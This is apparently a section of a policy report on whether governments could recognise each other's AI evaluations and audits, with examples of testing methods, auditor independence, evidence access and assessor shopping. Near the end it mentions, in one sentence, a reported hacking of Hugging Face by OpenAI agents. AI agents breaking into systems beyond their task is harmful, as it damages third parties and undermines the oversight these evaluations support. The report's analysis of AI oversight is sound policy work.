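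No mutual recognition agreement appears to cover AI yet. The EU's older agreements, with countries such as Japan and Australia, cover specific product sectors, and AI doesn't seem to be one of them. The closest step is a plan for talks with Canada. In the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), the two sides planned "exploratory talks towards the potential future mutual recognition" of conformity assessments for AI-enabled products, possibly through a protocol to their trade agreement, CETA. The Government of Canada's *Agenda* (2026) for the CETA regulators' forum, which met five months later, lists the protocol as a new item, alongside items on heavy-duty vehicle charging and biomass combustors, but has no item on AI.

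Canada and the EU have some groundwork in place. Their accreditation bodies have renewed their own agreement for five years, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *Canada and the European Union strengthen accreditation partnership with a five-year renewal*. But Canada had no general AI law when it announced the talks, because its draft had died in Parliament in January 2025. Canadian laboratories could test products against the EU's Act, but European laboratories would have no Canadian equivalent to test against.

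Even a signed agreement would cover little of what a developer publishes. Article 39 concerns notified bodies, which the Act requires for some biometric systems and for AI inside certain products, such as medical devices, but not for the lender's assistant or the language model it runs on. A Canadian body would also have to match a system that the EU is still building. In a recital to the Digital Omnibus, the Council of the EU attributes part of the Act's heavy compliance burden to the slow creation of national conformity assessment frameworks.

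Besides listing laboratories, the two sides of an agreement on AI model evaluations would have to use comparable methods, trust the evaluators, and have access to the evidence behind a result. They would also have to keep the power to retest models and withdraw recognition.

### Comparable methods

Most of the work on methods happens in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of government AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They include the governments of three of the lender's four markets (the US federal government represents Colorado), but not China's.

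In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for evaluators independent of the developer. Its most useful rule for recognition separates how a model produces answers from how the evaluator grades them. Grading should always use the same criteria and the same kind of grader, but prompts and settings may vary with the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at its best should adapt the prompts to that model, while one who wants to make comparisons should hold them constant.

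Suppose a British institute tunes its prompts and finds that a model solves 60% of a set of chemistry problems, while a Korean institute uses plain prompts and finds 40%. Both results may be right, because the first measured the model's best performance and the second its ordinary performance. An agreement to treat the two institutes' scores as interchangeable would have to specify which kind of performance a score measures.

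Two competent institutes can also get different scores by chance alone. The guidance suggests tuning prompts on 70–80% of the questions and reporting results only on the held-out 20–30%. With 500 questions, that could leave 100 for the final score. If the model's true score is 50%, the standard error is 5 points, and the scores of two institutes each using their own 100 questions could easily differ by up to 14 points (1.96 × √2 × 5). With 1,000 final questions each, the difference falls to about 4 points. A treaty would need to allow for chance differences, or they would look like a failure by one of the institutes.

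Under the guidance, evaluators should also record the model version, the host, the code version and all relevant settings, and keep full logs. This would resolve much of the confusion over which snapshot a published score describes. Since hosts may serve faulty or compressed copies, evaluators should compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. That is sensible, but it makes the independent test depend on the developer's own numbers. An evaluator that gets a worse result than the developer will look for its own mistake first, although the developer may be at fault, as OpenAI was when it misconfigured its HealthBench runs.

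The larger limit is how few kinds of test the guidance covers.

| Kind of test | Example | Covered by the July 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tests that software or another model grades | Chemistry questions | Yes |
| Refusal tests and red-teaming | Anthropic's harmful requests in seven languages | No |
| Tests of agents with tools | OpenAI's simulated workplaces | No, though many of the practices apply |
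| Tests of how a model tends to behave | Whether the loan assistant favours some names | No |
| Expert assessments and human uplift trials | Specialists rating help with a weapon | No |

The network also left out how to interpret results, so two governments could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

Some members have started on the missing parts. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint test of AI agents, led by the UK, Singapore and Japan, that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The first two are risks for a loan assistant that reads credit files. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

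Testing a whole system, such as the lender's assistant, is further behind. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but not on how to do so. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that this matters because people encounter AI through applications. Its advice includes building realistic test environments and measuring how a system reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Members also disagreed about how flexible a report template should be. An authority that receives reports from nine others will want to find the model version and the failure count in the same place each time.

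### Evaluators whom both sides trust

The EU's AI Office has begun to define what makes a good outside evaluator of the most powerful AI models. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an evaluator should have domain expertise and evaluation skills, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts gave positive feedback but raised concerns, and the Office may still change its views.

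According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), these requirements concern only evaluators that developers engage under the Code of Practice, not the independent experts the Commission may appoint to test a model. The scores could still be useful abroad, because a Korean or Canadian authority could interpret them without adopting EU law. It would need separate scores for expertise and independence, because a team that left a developer last year may know its models extremely well but have little independence, and an average would hide that difference.

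The Office has also tried a form of peer review. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that evaluators had reviewed outside assessments of AI models at a workshop, to inform a later EU act on how to evaluate models. Accreditation bodies check one another in a similar way, but this was a single workshop and the Commission planned no more.

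The United States is relying on commitments from the companies. In September 2026, President Trump and six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The firms have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for the control standards and board reviews, so the companies will pick their auditors before they settle the standards for the controls.

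Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Each side of a mutual recognition agreement needs a public authority that vouches for its assessors and can remove them, but an auditor that a company chooses under a voluntary accord has no such authority behind it. An auditor that the developer hires and pays may also score badly on the AI Office's test of financial independence.

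Illinois has gone further than the accord. Its law, signed by the governor in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. But a US state can't conclude a treaty, so the EU would have to negotiate any agreement on these audits with the federal government, which doesn't require them. The EU could also decide to treat an Illinois audit report as evidence without an agreement.

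Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger arrangement, with an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is a more encouraging precedent within the United States than abroad. For more than a decade, China prevented the board from fully inspecting Chinese audit firms. It allowed full inspections in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, but few countries have that kind of leverage over an AI developer.

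### Access to the evidence

How far a government can trust a foreign audit depends on what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues grade that trust with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them and can mainly describe the properties of one system. At the highest level, they could rule out material deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. They set the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Audits at that level use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Nobody can yet carry out the third or fourth, for technical and organisational reasons. Any agreement signed soon would therefore recognise audits that rely partly on the developer's own statements.

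The levels could still help governments negotiate, for example by agreeing to accept level 1 audits for some purposes and require level 2 for others. As with Common Criteria, though, a level describes how closely auditors looked, not what they examined. The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as dependence on AI. A biased loan score might count as unintended behaviour, but an audit could reach a high level without testing any loan scores.

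Secrecy is a harder problem. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), calls for sharing enough information for others to understand and trust a result. Canada's institute also accepts "selective disclosure", withholding details such as test data on biological weapons or successful attacks on a model's safeguards. If a British institute tells Canada that a model gives little help with pathogens but keeps the test questions secret, Canada has to take the conclusion on trust.

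An AI agreement could use confidential reports like the smart card industry's, sent through a secure channel between named institutes. But governments share secrets about weapons with only a few allies, so the channel would probably connect only a handful of countries, and Kenya might get less from it than Canada.

### Testing again and withdrawing recognition

Aviation authorities kept the power to review foreign products themselves, and AI regulators would need the same power. Unlike an aircraft, a hosted model can become unavailable for review when its developer retires it. An agreement would therefore have to require developers to keep each tested snapshot available to the authorities for as long as anyone relies on its results. The storage and engineering would cost developers much less than serving the model to the public.

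The EU already has part of this power. For general-purpose models, the Commission can request information, run its own evaluations, impose fines and remove models from the market. So far it has used the mildest of these, the information request. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

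Withdrawal of recognition also has to be much faster than in older treaties. The 1998 US–EU agreement allowed about 20 days for suspending a laboratory, which suited machines that stayed the same in the meantime, but a hosted model can change in an afternoon. A safer rule would tie recognition to a specific model snapshot, so that it ends automatically when the model changes. The authorities would then need the power to suspend recognition only for errors in the test, careless evaluators, and new attacks that make an old result meaningless.

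Any government that withdraws recognition should also have to tell the others why. Uuk relays a *Financial Times* report in which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned that incidents such as the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents are often international and likely to recur. If Korea finds that a model leaks credit files, a French lender that rents the same version needs to know that week.

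### Why developers' own results fit badly, and a possible reply

Almost all the evaluation results a deployer can read today come from the developer, and recognition treaties mostly don't cover them. These treaties depend on governments vouching for assessors, and no government vouches for Anthropic's refusal tests. Even if one did, the usual sanction for poor testing wouldn't work. A regulator can strike off a poor electrical laboratory and send manufacturers to a better one, but it couldn't replace Anthropic as the assessor in the same way, because nobody outside the company routinely has access to the model without its safeguards.

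The best option is to combine a supplier's declaration with an audit. The developer would run its tests and sign a declaration about a named snapshot of the model. An accredited auditor would check that the developer ran the tests as described and repeat some of them. Other governments would then recognise the auditor's report, a kind of document their treaties already cover.

The OECD's scheme for chemical data is a precedent for recognising AI evaluations across borders. Good laboratory practice applies to chemical companies' own laboratories as well as independent ones, so regulators already accept data from firms with an interest in the result. Government inspections and common test guidelines allow them to do so.

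An auditor could rerun only a sample of a developer's results. Suppose a system card reports 200 results and the auditor reruns 30 chosen at random. If 10 of the 200 are materially wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 81%. If only two are wrong, the chance is about 28%. An audit of this size would probably expose a developer that often misreports, but it would usually miss an isolated error. Auditors could improve their odds by always rerunning the few results that other firms rely on most.

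The EU already places duties on AI developers but has limited capacity to verify what they declare. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the most demanding duties under the AI Act rest on developers' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

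Apart from automated ability tests, AI has few agreed evaluation methods for an auditor to check against, so an audit might confirm only that the developer followed its own plan. An audit could also confirm that the developer reported its tests honestly even if those tests were insufficient. For example, a bias test in which every application is in fluent English would pass.

### Dangerous abilities

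Results on dangerous abilities are the most transferable between countries. Whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen, for example, depends on the model and the biology, and hardly at all on the law or population of the country where it is deployed. A careful British test of the unrestricted model is good evidence for deployers in Seoul and Denver, provided they use the same snapshot and don't add tools that supply skills the model lacks.

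Governments may still disagree about how much help is too much. A country with weak controls on laboratory supplies has reason to set a lower limit than one where buyers of dangerous materials need a licence, but it could still accept the British measurements. The obstacles to doing so are mostly secrecy and the lack of agreed methods, since the network's guidance does not cover uplift trials or expert red-teaming.

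### Harmful content

The correct answers in content tests depend on local law and language. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, while the US constitution protects it as speech. Under China's security assessment, a model should refuse certain political questions that a French user would expect it to answer. No single refusal rate can be right for all these countries, because the same answer can pass in one and fail in another.

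The prompts and answers from a content test can be reused across jurisdictions more easily than its score. If a developer keeps its 10,000 prompts and answers, a German authority can have its own judge label them under German law without running the model again.

Relabelling works only for the prompts and languages included in the original test. If no prompt mentions the Holocaust, relabelling won't show how the model responds to questions about it. The network's members agree that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures. A foreign test could therefore replace part of a local one, with the importing country adding prompts for its own laws and languages.

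### Discrimination

Discrimination results transfer least well between jurisdictions, partly because the groups being compared differ. New York's hiring audits use American racial and ethnic categories, while South Korea's human rights law includes region of birth among its grounds of discrimination. American bias tests usually change the applicant's name, because names in the US often suggest race. Korean names seldom reveal a person's home region, though a school or an old address might. A Korean translation of the American test would therefore detect little regional discrimination.

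Differences in population matter even when the groups are the same. Suppose a loan assistant approves 80% of applicants with a steady income and 40% of the rest, and takes no notice of ethnicity. In one country, half of the majority and half of the minority have a steady income. Both groups have an approval rate of 60%, and the ratio between them is 1.00. In a second country, 60% of the majority have a steady income but only 20% of the minority:

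Majority: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%

Minority: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

The ratio is now 0.75, although the assistant hasn't changed. Whether that is unlawful depends on whether the lender can justify its use of income, which the second country's courts will decide under their own law. A regulator there could learn nothing about this ratio from the first country's report, even if the report was accurate, honest and fully audited.

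The report could still provide useful evidence in another country if the model and instructions stay the same, for example by showing that approval depended on income and not on ethnicity as such. The test design could also be reused with new groups and new signals. A recognition agreement for discrimination would therefore cover methods and laboratories, but each country would still need its own measurements.

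### Shared evaluations and the objections to them

Governments could share the results of tests that would come out the same in every country and run the other tests themselves. Suppose a thorough test of dangerous abilities costs $2 million per model and a local test of content and bias costs $200,000. Ten governments that each ran both would spend $22 million in total. If they shared one test of dangerous abilities and each ran its own local test, they would spend $4 million. Only one team would then need access to the model without safeguards, which reduces the chance of a leak.

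*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD, reports a growing consensus that AI evaluations fall short, even among countries that regulate AI very differently. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter urges the EU to support. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which financial regulators agree on non-binding recommendations. A similar board for AI could spread good methods and warnings, but it couldn't make one country accept another's evaluation results.

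One objection is that sharing would make weak methods uniform. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that evaluation software pipelines introduce silent failures and that high benchmark scores routinely mislead teams. The network's guidance recommends common evaluation software, such as Inspect and Moonshot, because home-made code has more bugs. That is good advice for a single institute, but if all ten use the same package, a silent fault in it gives them all the same wrong answer, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

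This is a strong objection to a single mandatory test but a weaker one to common reporting rules. Institutes can record the same details about every evaluation while using different questions and graders, which makes their disagreements informative. For the most dangerous abilities, it would be worth paying for two independent teams. In the example above, a second team would raise the cost from $4 million to $6 million, still far below $22 million.

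Another objection is that developers would seek out the laxest assessor. If every country must accept a pass from any recognised body, a developer needs only one pass. Suppose five equally good assessors each have a 10% chance of passing a defective model, and their errors are independent. A developer that can try them in turn without disclosing failures has a 41% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.9⁵). If one assessor is weaker than the others, the developer will try that one first.

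The AI Act already has rules against shopping for a lenient assessor. A provider that applies to a notified body must declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another, and notified bodies tell each other about the certificates they refuse. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. Such rules would need to apply across borders, with one register of every assessment a developer starts, including those it abandons.

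Of the objections to recognition, governments are most likely to act on the loss of national control. The US member of the network is part of the standards agency NIST (2026), which has said it will "advocate for U.S. interests" there as well as for good measurement. The Canadian and European statement announcing the recognition talks also has a section on "sovereign technological capacity". Both positions leave room for cooperation, but they make it unlikely that a government will let a foreign institute decide which models its banks and hospitals may use.

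Governments give up less control if they recognise each other's measurements but make their own decisions. Korea could accept a British finding about pathogens, set its own threshold for acceptable risk, and still require a lender to test its scores on Korean applicants. A developer that passed in Britain would not be guaranteed to pass in Korea, so companies would save on repeated testing but still need separate approvals.
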